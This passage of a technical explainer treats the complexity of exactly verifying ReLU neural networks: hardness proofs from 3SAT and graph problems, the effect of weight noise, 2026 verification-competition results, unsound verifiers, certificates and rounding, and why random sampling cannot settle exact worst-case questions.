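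To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it. But they gave no argument that a violating input with a manageable number of digits always exists, which is needed because inputs are real numbers. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, with one bit for each ReLU, and check it by solving the linear program for that pattern. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial length, so this also limits the number of digits in the violating input. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs, since the problem takes only polynomial time when that number is bounded.

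The hardness proof starts from *3SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses of three *literals* (variables or their negations), such as "X1 or not X2 or X3", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. The network built from a formula has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and must reject inputs such as 0.5 that stand for neither. The expression Katz and colleagues used for this, ReLU(s − x) + ReLU(x + s − 1) with a small constant s, does not work. They claimed that it lies between 0 and s only when x is close to 0 or 1, but it is also 0 at x = 0.5. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this part in a different way in a later version, but did not repair the part about the number of digits.

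Exact verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with v variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange build a network with 2v + m ReLUs. The network sums |x − 1/2| over all inputs, using two ReLUs per input, and subtracts one ReLU per clause. A clause's ReLU is positive if every literal in the clause is false. With inputs between 0 and 1, the sum reaches v/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the subtracted terms are then all zero only if every clause is true. So the output can reach v/2 if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. They also show, using a separate construction with more layers, that the problem stays hard even if every weight and bias is one of three numbers, one negative, one zero and one positive.

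Shrinking the input region doesn't remove the worst case either. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) starts from the problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph with positive and negative edge weights can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The paper builds a network that has one input for each node and computes the sum of w·|x_i − x_j| over all edges, with two ReLUs per edge. Its output is positive somewhere exactly when such a division exists. Halving the input halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Shifting the network can place this behaviour inside any region that contains a small ball. The first two ReLUs of the toy network show how this is possible, because their bends pass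 through the centre of the square, which makes them unstable for every r above zero.

A single violating input refutes a specification, but no comparably short certificate is known for showing that a specification holds, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists in general. When branch and bound verifies a specification, its proof is the whole tree of closed subproblems.

### Few inputs or few layers

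The number 2^U overstates the work when the input has few dimensions, because most patterns never occur. With two inputs, each first-layer ReLU bends along a straight line in the plane. Forty such lines cut the plane into at most 821 pieces, far fewer than the 2^40 possible patterns. For 1,000 lines the limit is 500,501.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse an algorithm that uses this. Let n be the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer (not a sample count here) and ℓ the number of layers, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden. In d dimensions, the n bends of the first hidden layer divide the input space into at most about n^d pieces. On each piece, the neurons of the second hidden layer receive affine functions of x, so their bends are also flat and cut the piece into at most about n^d smaller ones. After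 all the hidden layers, there are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. The algorithm lists them and solves a linear program on each, so it takes n^((ℓ−1)d) time multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

For fixed d and ℓ this is polynomial, but the exponent grows quickly as they increase. With 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the number of pieces can exceed 10^23. With 784 inputs, almost all of the 2^1000 activation patterns can occur.

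An algorithm whose running time was exponential in d alone, such as 2^d times a fixed power of n, would be much faster. Froese and colleagues showed in 2024 that a similar algorithm exists for a related problem, deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. It takes about (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial. Whether verification also has such an algorithm was an open problem until the 2026 paper showed that, under standard assumptions, it does not.

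The argument uses another graph problem, in which each node has one of k colours and the task is to decide whether k nodes, one of each colour, are all connected to one another. Froese and colleagues turn the graph into a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, one for each colour. Each node gets its own whole number, and setting a colour's input to that number selects the node. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of nodes, and the network can produce a higher output when an edge connects them. The largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the required group, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. Any algorithm that verified networks with few inputs quickly would therefore find small groups of this kind in large graphs just as quickly.

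The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* would rule that out. It is the unproven but widely used assumption that no algorithm solves 3SAT with v variables in time 2^o(v), that is, 2 to a power that grows more slowly than v. If it holds, the exponent in the enumeration algorithm must grow in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to ℓ when the input dimension is fixed. Froese and colleagues call enumeration "essentially optimal" in this sense. A better algorithm could still lower the constant in the exponent, which might matter a lot in practice.

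Even with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. One input can produce exponentially many straight pieces. For example, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so each repeated application doubles the number of pieces. Applying it 30 times takes 30 hidden layers with one unstable ReLU each and gives 2^30 pieces, over a billion, so every one of the 2^U patterns occurs.

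Froese and colleagues also prove that approximating a network's maximum output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so approximation does not avoid the difficulty in general. An incomplete verifier can be fast on every network only because it is allowed to return "unknown".

### A network that counts unsatisfied clauses

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a simple way to write a 3SAT formula as a network with one hidden layer, where each clause contributes four ReLUs.

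As before, each variable has an input between 0 and 1. The value of a literal is x for a variable and 1 − x for its negation, and L is the average of the three values in a clause. The four ReLUs of the clause contribute

(2/3)·[ReLU(v₁ − 1/2) + ReLU(v₂ − 1/2) + ReLU(v₃ − 1/2)] − ReLU(L − 1/3),

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the values of the literals. The network's output is the sum over all clauses.

If all inputs are 0 or 1 and a clause has k true literals, its first three ReLUs contribute k/3. The fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1, and nothing if k is 0. A satisfied clause therefore contributes 1/3 however many of its literals are true, and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0.

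A verifier also has to consider the inputs in between, and the construction would be useless if one of them gave a higher output. None does. Let δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ be the distances of the clause's inputs from the nearer of 0 and 1 (these have nothing to do with the error probability δ). The identity 2·ReLU(t) = t + |t| turns the clause's contribution into

min(L, 1/3) − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃)/3.

Now round every input to 0 or 1. If the rounded values satisfy the clause, its contribution becomes 1/3, and the formula shows that it can't have been higher before. If they don't satisfy it, all three literals had values at or below 1/2, which makes each value equal to its distance from 0. Then L = (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃)/3, so the contribution was at most 0, and after rounding it is exactly 0. Rounding never lowers the output, so some input made up of zeros and ones reaches the maximum:

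maximum output = (m − fewest unsatisfied clauses)/3.

The smallest unsatisfiable example uses three variables and all eight possible clauses on them. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the network's maximum output is 7/3. Soltanalian compares this network with one for a satisfiable formula, made by replacing one of the eight clauses with a copy of another. The second network's maximum is 8/3, and both networks have 32 ReLUs. The specification "output ≤ 2.5" is true for the first network and false for the second, so a complete verifier that tells them apart has solved a small 3SAT problem.

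This pair is easy because it has only three inputs. Soltanalian found the exact maximum for noisy versions of these networks by checking at most 8,436 candidate points for each, whereas 32 unstable ReLUs have about 4.3 billion on/off patterns. The problem becomes hard again when the number of variables grows along with the number of clauses. Soltanalian also built networks for 18 random formulas, with up to 188 ReLUs, and ran a mixed-integer solver on them. The solver's maxima agreed with the formula up to rounding error.

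### Does noise on the weights help?

Networks like these look fragile because their weights are exact fractions and the bends of different neurons coincide perfectly. Training never produces such coincidences, so perhaps verification is hard only for a few artificial networks, and slightly different weights would make it easy. Something similar is true of the simplex method for linear programs. It can take exponential time on specially built examples, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that adding a little random noise to the numbers makes its expected running time polynomial. Studying problems that an adversary chooses and random noise then perturbs is called *smoothed analysis*.

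Soltanalian applies it to verification. An adversary picks the network, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005) shifts every weight and bias. The model then clips the results to between −2 and 2 and rounds them to a fine grid so that a computer can store them. Soltanalian's theorem is that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which few researchers expect.

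The network's maximum output differs by only 1/3 between a satisfiable formula and one whose best assignment fails a single clause. The network has up to 14m + 4 weights and biases, and for large m their combined noise could easily exceed that difference. Soltanalian avoids this by starting from a stronger result about 3SAT. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3·m for the second. A threshold of 19m/60, halfway between these values, leaves a margin of m/60 (about 0.0167·m) on each side.

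The rest of the proof compares this margin with the effect of the noise. Shifting a weight or bias changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of the shift, and these multiples add up to at most 23m. The average size of a Gaussian shift is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009·m on average, roughly half the margin. Random variation around this average grows only like the square root of m. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is therefore at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% because every formula in the proof has at least 64 clauses.

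A fast verifier for noisy networks would then yield a fast randomised test for these formulas. The test would build the network, add the noise, run the verifier with a time limit and use its verdict as the answer. Noise, time-outs and small errors in generating the random numbers would together spoil the result in less than a third of the runs, and repeating the test would make the probability of error as small as desired.

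The amount of noise the proof's guarantee can tolerate depends on the size of the margin. Soltanalian measured this tolerance by joining up to 128 copies of the eight-clause network. It stayed at about 0.0011 however many copies were joined when every copy contained an unsatisfied clause, but fell to 0.0000085 at 128 copies when only one did. Noise may therefore remove a network's difficulty when that difficulty depends on one fine distinction, but not when it is spread over all the clauses.

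This is a single-author technical report from July 2026, and Soltanalian states that language-model tools did a substantial part of the proof exploration and drafting. The formula for the maximum is easy to check by hand, as above. The noise theorem has a longer proof, which deserves more caution until others have checked it, and it covers only small noise. In the experiments, noise of 0.063 sometimes changed the correct answer, and adding more copies didn't fix this, so the theorem doesn't settle whether larger noise makes verification easier.

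### What this leaves open about trained networks

These theorems show that every algorithm must be slow on *some* networks, but the networks in the proofs are translations of logical formulas and graphs, not networks that anyone trained. Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for hardness, such as having a hidden layer and weights of both signs. That is true, but it only places a trained network in a class that contains some hard networks. The toy network is in the same class, and verifying it exactly takes only four linear programs.

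Soltanalian lists several conditions under which polynomial-time algorithms remain possible: few inputs, few unstable neurons, special architectures, wide margins that result from training, and monotonicity. For example, if a network's output never falls when any input rises, its maximum over a box is at the corner where every input takes its largest value, so a single evaluation finds it no matter how many ReLUs are unstable.

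The theorems also describe how running time grows, without giving the time for a particular size. Even a proof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not show that a given network with 1,000 unstable neurons takes longer than a second to verify. There is also no known theorem guaranteeing that ordinary training produces networks that are easy to verify. How early the branches close depends on the margins of the specification, the looseness of the bounds and the order of the splits, and researchers can measure this only by running the verifiers, as the annual competition does.

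## How large a network can exact verifiers handle, and how sure is the answer?

In July 2026, the organisers of the annual verification competition tested thirteen programs on 3,618 problems, called instances, grouped into sets called benchmarks. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets the time limits for its instances, which may total at most six hours. For a benchmark of 200 images, that leaves under two minutes per image. Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks that exceeded the cap, one of them at 15 hours. The organisers rented machines of equal cost from Amazon, and ten of the thirteen programs ran on one with a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

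Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the same cap, machines and points for the previous year in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The largest network had 138 million parameters (weights and biases) in both years. In 2025, nine of the 25 benchmarks were in a side track because fewer than half of the teams had voted for them. Seven of those nine, including the one with the largest network and the only one built around transformers, moved to the main track in 2026, so more teams now want to be scored on them.

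The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won, as it did in 2025. It proved 1,982 specifications and refuted 1,182, which together cover 94% of the instances. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers, followed by PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637.

These totals are a poor guide to how a verifier would do on an arbitrary network. A single benchmark supplied 1,080 of the instances, some proposers removed easy instances, and teams tune their programs to individual benchmarks. The winning team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. For comparison, the organisers included SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that searches for a counterexample with a standard attack and then tries to prove the property without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, so most violations were easy to find, but it completed only 544 proofs, so most proofs took more work.

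The results of α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks show how loosely difficulty depends on size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
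| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Its ten properties date from 2017, when verifying one could take days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN took less than 2.4 seconds on each of the first ten.

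The TinyImageNet, vision transformer and VGG16 specifications all require a classifier to keep the same label when a photograph's pixels change slightly. For the transformers, each colour value may change by 1/255, a single brightness step.

### Why a large network can be easy and a small one hard

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 specifications, but left 77 of the 200 transformer specifications undecided although the transformers are about 1,800 times smaller. The time limits explain part of the difference, since VGG16 allowed 20 minutes per instance and the transformers only 100 seconds. The input region also matters. Some VGG16 specifications let just one pixel change. A neuron in that network's first layer sees only a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. All the others receive a constant, and a ReLU with a constant input is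 stable. The effect spreads in later layers, but it starts out very small. MetaRoom, which tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves, similarly allows movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Networks with few inputs can also be easy to verify regardless of size, because a verifier can split the input region directly. One benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five programs solved all of it.

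PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 VGG16 specifications but none of the 68 that hold in LSNC-ReLU, whose network has only 275 parameters. LSNC-ReLU concerns the controller of a simulated drone, and its input regions are rings in the space of the drone's possible states instead of small neighbourhoods of one point. PyRAT had only about 27 seconds per instance, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances under the same limit.

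The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Its proposers take an existing network and specification and rewrite the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The toy network's stable third ReLU shows how this is possible. Replacing ReLU(x1 + 3) with

3 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1)

leaves the output unchanged everywhere on the square, but adds two unstable neurons and raises U from 2 to 4. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances of this benchmark, and PyRAT solved 94.

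Loose bounds are another source of difficulty in small networks. The triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU separately, so it ignores how the neurons depend on one another. For the toy network, the two triangles together give

ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 + 2,

which led to the earlier upper bound of 1 on f. But the two ReLUs can't both be large at the same input, and their sum is in fact at most x1 + 1. With this joint bound, f is at most 0.5·x1 − 0.5, which is never above 0. The specification "f ≤ 0.1" then follows without any splitting. Computing joint bounds for every group of neurons would be too expensive, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a few neurons, using the heuristics that normally choose where to split. On fully connected networks for handwritten digits, this let their verifier Marabou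 solve 49% more problems.

Transformers add a further complication because their attention layers multiply together values that each depend on the input. The function therefore isn't affine even after the verifier has fixed every ReLU on or off.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. In initial tests for a benchmark of such networks, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The most accurate network classified 85% of small photographs correctly, compared with over 95% for ordinary classifiers, and the verifier still timed out on 14% of its images.

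### The distance to a language model

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG16. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion. The vision transformers are a better comparison than VGG16 because language models are also transformers, and Kimi K2 is more than 13 million times as large as either vision transformer. The proposers also simplified the vision transformers, using only two or three layers and replacing layer normalisation, a standard component, with a normalisation that is affine after training.

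Language models differ from image networks even more in the properties to be verified than in size. An image specification covers every point of a small box, whereas a language model takes as input a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so its possible inputs are separate points. It also generates its answer one token at a time, using each token as input to produce the next, so a verifier would have to analyze hundreds of linked runs of the network. Checking whether its free text follows a rule also relies on a judge instead of an inequality.

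The closest benchmark in the competition is safeNLP, whose specifications concern sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. The verified network has 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs don't cover that model. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and refuting 662.

### Verifiers can be wrong

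In the competition, a claim that a specification holds counts as correct unless another program finds a valid counterexample.

ACT, a program from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 transformer specifications as proven, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks for the benchmark. All 200 results may be correct, but the proposers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten wrong answers.

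The penalty discourages guessing but doesn't prevent it. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so a program gains points on average by answering whenever its answer is more than 93.75% likely to be correct. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and if its search suggests there are none, it reports that the specification holds. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, it reported 115 specifications as proven and incurred no penalty. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it gave 19 correct answers and two wrong ones, for a score of −110 points.

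On the main track, Agate had 955 incorrect results, many caused by a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The other programs had 180 between them, including 94 from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. These figures include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples.

Two benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. One of them, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so a verifier with a bug might wrongly report a proof. α,β-CROWN proved 14 of the benchmark's 60 specifications, refuted 45 and received its one penalty on the last. No program found a valid counterexample to that specification, so the penalty was probably for an invalid counterexample, not a false proof. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, all on specifications that other programs refuted with valid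 counterexamples.

SAT ReLU is a test based on the hardness proofs. It encodes 100 random 3SAT formulas as networks, using a construction much like Sälzer and Lange's. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the designer knows which. Four programs got all 100 right. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because random formulas with at most 100 variables are easy for modern solvers. A perfect score is only statistical evidence that a verifier is correct. If a bug made a verifier "prove" 6% of false specifications of this kind, the verifier would still have about a 4.5% chance of handling all 50 false ones correctly.

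Vibecheck shows how much can depend on such tests. Its developers had Claude Code, a programming agent, write it over two months. It finished second, with no penalties in either track.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier could make this trust unnecessary by producing a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. For the toy network and "f ≤ 0.1", the certificate would list the three regions that branch and bound closed, each with the calculation that bounds f there. For instance, where both unstable ReLUs are on, f = 1.5·x1 − 1.5, which is at most 0 because x1 ≤ 1.

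The checker has to confirm that the regions cover the square and that the arithmetic is right, which it can do with exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits, so bugs in the search or in the graphics-card code can't make the checker accept a false proof. The drawback is that proofs get longer as the number of subproblems grows. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal.

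### Real numbers and rounded ones

Even a correct certificate doesn't rule out rounding errors in the deployed network. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs.

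Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. To stay sound, it must round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or allow for the error another way. Of the thirteen programs, PyRAT is the only one whose developers explicitly claim floating-point soundness, and only for ordinary processors, but in 2026 it ran on a machine with a graphics card.

The competition's 2026 rules require an exact counterexample to overturn a proof, but they give full points for a near miss, where the input is allowed and the output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001. Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, and this happened at least once in a benchmark of 50 specifications for a car's adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one specification was both "proven" and "refuted".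 None of the three programs received a penalty, probably because of the rule on near misses.

### Proving the wrong specification

A correct proof can also fail to establish what its users care about. LSNC-ReLU replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. A proof of stability therefore applies to that network, and extending it to a real drone requires a separate bound on how much the two differ. In an object-detection benchmark, the specification holds as long as at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the object, so a network could satisfy it while also outputting boxes for objects that aren't there.

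Each safeNLP specification is a box meant to cover the different ways of phrasing a sentence. It is the smallest box around a set of generated variants of the sentence, each converted into a list of numbers. A phrasing that wasn't generated may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 refutations may describe failures that no user could trigger.

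## Why does sampling not solve the exact problem?

For ε = δ = 0.01, a sampling test needs 26,492 runs on any network, including the networks built from 3SAT formulas that make exact verification NP-hard. That many runs is enough because the test only estimates the probability that a random input violates the property, to within ε and with confidence at least 1 − δ, whereas exact verification must determine whether any input violates it.

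Take a specification of the form "f ≤ t" on a box, with D uniform. If f exceeds t at some point, then because f is continuous it exceeds t on a small neighbourhood of that point, which has positive volume. The specification therefore holds everywhere exactly when p = 0. This equivalence can fail for "f < t", as the right-hand edge of the toy square showed. A verifier has to determine whether p is zero or merely tiny, but a sampling test only has to bound p, for example between 0 and 0.01, and that bound is true in both cases.

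### Two networks that a tester can't tell apart

Suppose networks A and B give different outputs only on a set S of inputs, which has probability p under D. A satisfies the specification, while B violates it on S. The chance that n independent samples all miss S is (1 − p)^n, which is at least 1 − np. When they all miss, the tester has the same data for both networks, so any analysis of that data must give both the same verdict.

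Now require the tester to be right about each network with probability at least 1−δ. For A, the verdict must be "holds" with at least that probability. The chance that the samples give this verdict for A and also miss S is at least (1 − p)^n − δ, and in that case the tester wrongly reaches the same verdict for B. This chance can be at most δ, so

(1 − p)^n ≤ 2δ, which implies n ≥ (1 − 2δ)/p.

At δ = 0.01, the first inequality gives n ≥ 3.9/p, approximately, and the second, which is weaker, gives n ≥ 0.98/p. The simplest rule, which answers "holds" if no sample violates the specification, needs about 4.6/p samples, so a better statistical method could reduce the number by at most about 15%.

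It is easy to build a network like B. Add this term to the toy network:

10·ReLU(1 − 100·|x1 − 0.3| − 100·|x2|).

The added term takes five more ReLUs, two for each absolute value and one for the outside. It is zero except in a diamond around (0.3, 0) that covers one part in 20,000 of the square. At the centre of the diamond, it raises the output from −1.05 to 8.95, so the new network violates the specification "f ≤ 0.1", which the original satisfies. A tester who draws 26,492 random points will miss the diamond 27% of the time, or 98.7% of the time if both 100s become 1,000s. The diamond can be made arbitrarily narrow, so no fixed n is enough for every network. A verifier avoids this bound because it analyses the weights, which define the added term.

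Choosing the inputs more cleverly helps only if outputs outside S give a clue to where S is. SobolBox, for example, starts its local optimisation from the samples with the most extreme outputs (Kaulen et al.). Methods for estimating rare events also rely on such clues. In the right-hand triangle of the toy square, the output rises towards the edge x1 = 1, and nothing outside the diamond indicates where the bump is.

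Trained networks can have small violating regions too. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of agents to play a grid game or steer a robot, and mapped their violating inputs with a verification tool. They found that these inputs can cluster in small regions that ordinary testing is likely to miss.

A violation rate may still be a useful indicator of the worst case. For image classifiers, Baluta and colleagues found a strong correlation between the largest radius at which the violation rate p stays below a small threshold and the perturbation size that well-known attacks need. But they also sketch two classifiers that these measures rank in opposite order. The classifier whose nearest violating input is farther away has a larger share of violating inputs around the image.

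### A formula with a single solution

Soltanalian builds a network from a 3SAT formula, using four ReLUs per clause. This network shows how small p can be. If the formula has m clauses, the network's maximum output is m/3 when the formula has a solution and at most (m − 1)/3 when it doesn't. The specification "output ≤ (m − 1)/3" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

Rounding each coordinate of an input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so if an input violates this specification, the rounded input does too. An input of zeros and ones violates the specification only if it satisfies every clause. If the formula has v variables and a single solution, every violating input rounds to that solution, so all of them lie in one cube with sides of length 1/2 and volume 2^−v.

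For 40 variables, this gives p ≤ 2^−40, so at most one input in 1.1 trillion is a violation. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one violating input, we need at least 3.3 trillion samples.

The true p is much smaller still. For inputs that round to the solution, Soltanalian's proof shows the output falls short of m/3 by at least V/3. Here V is the sum of each variable's distance from its rounded value times the number of times it appears in the formula. A violation requires V < 1. Every variable appears at least once, since otherwise changing its value would give a second solution. The 40 distances must therefore add up to less than 1, so the violating inputs lie in a corner of volume 1/40!, or about 10^−48. A tester would need more than 10^48 samples to have a good chance of finding one.

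Someone who knows how the network was built could do much better by checking all 2^40 corners of the box, which takes 1.1 trillion runs and settles the question. A solver that works directly with the clauses usually needs a tiny fraction of that computation.

With 26,492 samples, a tester would almost certainly find no violation and report that p is at most 0.01. This would be correct, but the tester would report the same thing for a formula with no solution.

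### Randomness and additive error

A sampling test relaxes the exact problem in two ways. It may be wrong with probability δ, and its estimate of p may be off by up to ε. Nobody has shown that either relaxation is enough on its own.

A fast randomised algorithm that decides whether p is exactly zero, even one that reads the network's weights, could also quickly solve 3SAT and therefore every problem in NP. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

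Now suppose the algorithm may be off by ε but can't use randomness. A fixed list of test inputs is not safe in general, because a network could satisfy the specification near those inputs and violate it almost everywhere else. Such a network would pass every test even though its p is close to 1.

However, a single list can work for every network of a given size if it is long enough. By the earlier union-bound estimate, a random list of about 110 billion inputs will very likely work at ε = 0.01 for all networks with a million 32-bit weights, so at least one such list must exist. The difficulty is constructing one quickly without randomness.

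Shaltiel and Umans (2004), in *Pseudorandomness for Approximate Counting and Sampling*, discuss how to estimate, without randomness, how often a Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) outputs 1. A *pseudorandom generator* efficiently constructs a short list of inputs on which every small circuit outputs 1 about as often as it does on all inputs. Building one amounts to proving that some explicit problem requires large circuits, which is beyond current methods. Under widely accepted but unproven assumptions, such generators exist, and allowing additive error would then be enough to make the estimate efficient without randomness. Chen and Ren (2020) show that even non-trivial algorithms for this estimation would imply strong new lower bounds on circuits.

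These results also apply to neural networks because ReLUs can simulate logic gates. On inputs of 0 and 1, "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1) and "not x" is 1 − x. Estimating p for every network is therefore at least as hard as estimating how often a circuit outputs 1.

For some special families of formulas, allowing additive error makes deterministic counting tractable in theory. *A Note on Approximate Counting for k-DNF* (Trevisan, 2004) gives a deterministic algorithm that estimates the fraction of assignments satisfying a 3SAT formula to within ε, in time proportional to the formula's length for a fixed ε. The algorithm looks for clauses that share no variables. A random assignment satisfies each such clause with probability 7/8, independently of the others. If there are 35 of them, fewer than 1% of assignments satisfy the formula, so 0 is an acceptable estimate at ε = 0.01. If the largest such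 collection has fewer than 35 clauses, every other clause shares a variable with it. The algorithm then tries all values of the collection's variables, which shortens the remaining clauses, and repeats the process on them. There can be as many as 2^102 values to try, so the result is more theoretical than practical. For the formula with 40 variables and one solution, 0 is an acceptable estimate, so the estimate doesn't show whether a solution exists.

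Allowing an additive error makes the problem easy when the error is in p, but not when it is in the maximum output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks with at most four neurons per layer whose output becomes their next input. Finding their maximum output over a given number of rounds is NP-hard, even with an additive error of any constant below 1/4 allowed.

### Exact counts and constant-factor estimates

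If the inputs come from a finite set, one could also ask for the exact number of violating inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is *#P-complete*. The class #P consists of problems of counting the certificates for an NP problem, such as the assignments that satisfy a formula. The proof restricts inputs to 0 and 1 and uses a translation from 3SAT in which each solution corresponds to exactly one violating input. Exact counting appears to be much harder than finding one violation. According to the textbook chapter *Randomness and Counting*, an algorithm that could count exactly would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with P and NP.

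Marzari and colleagues also built an exact counter. It uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any violating input and whether it contains any acceptable one. If the region contains both, the counter splits it in two and checks each half the same way. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, counting took more than three hours with two inputs and did not finish in 24 hours with five.

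For one of the two-input networks, the exact violation rate was 55.22%. The faster method, CountingProVe, placed it between 54.13% and 57.5% with 99% confidence after 34 minutes. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 9,300 random inputs would give an interval of the same width at the same confidence, and a network this small can process them in well under a second. When the violation rate p is large and an additive error is acceptable, plain sampling is hard to improve on.

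Estimating p to within a constant factor is at least as hard as exact verification, because the estimate would determine whether p = 0. For example, an estimate within a factor of 2 of p is zero exactly when p is zero. Shaltiel and Umans note that the corresponding problem for circuits is NP-hard.

Estimating the number of violating inputs becomes feasible if a randomised algorithm can call a solver for NP problems. The algorithm adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining inputs, and uses the solver after each one to check whether any violating input is left. If none remain after about k constraints, there were roughly 2^k violating inputs at the start. Repeating the process makes the estimate more reliable. If the solver is a complete verifier, each check could still take exponential time.

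CountingProVe also works by repeated halving, but it splits the input region at the median of sampled violations and keeps a random half. Marzari and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that a property had no violations on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. CountingProVe ran for about four hours on the same property and network, and showed only that the violation rate was between 0 and 2.54%. About 180 random draws without a violation would have given the same upper bound.

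### From samples to a universal claim

Samples can support a claim about every input if the tester knows how fast the output can change. A function f is *L-Lipschitz* in the maximum norm if changing every input coordinate by at most s changes the output by at most L·s. Suppose that f is L-Lipschitz on the unit box, where each of the d coordinates lies between 0 and 1, and that f exceeds the threshold t by a margin m at some point. (The letter m no longer counts clauses.) The output then stays above t at every input whose coordinates all differ from that point's by less than m/L. Even if the point is in a corner of the box, these inputs fill a cube with sides of length m/L, as long as m/L is at most 1. Under the uniform distribution,

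p ≥ (m/L)^d.

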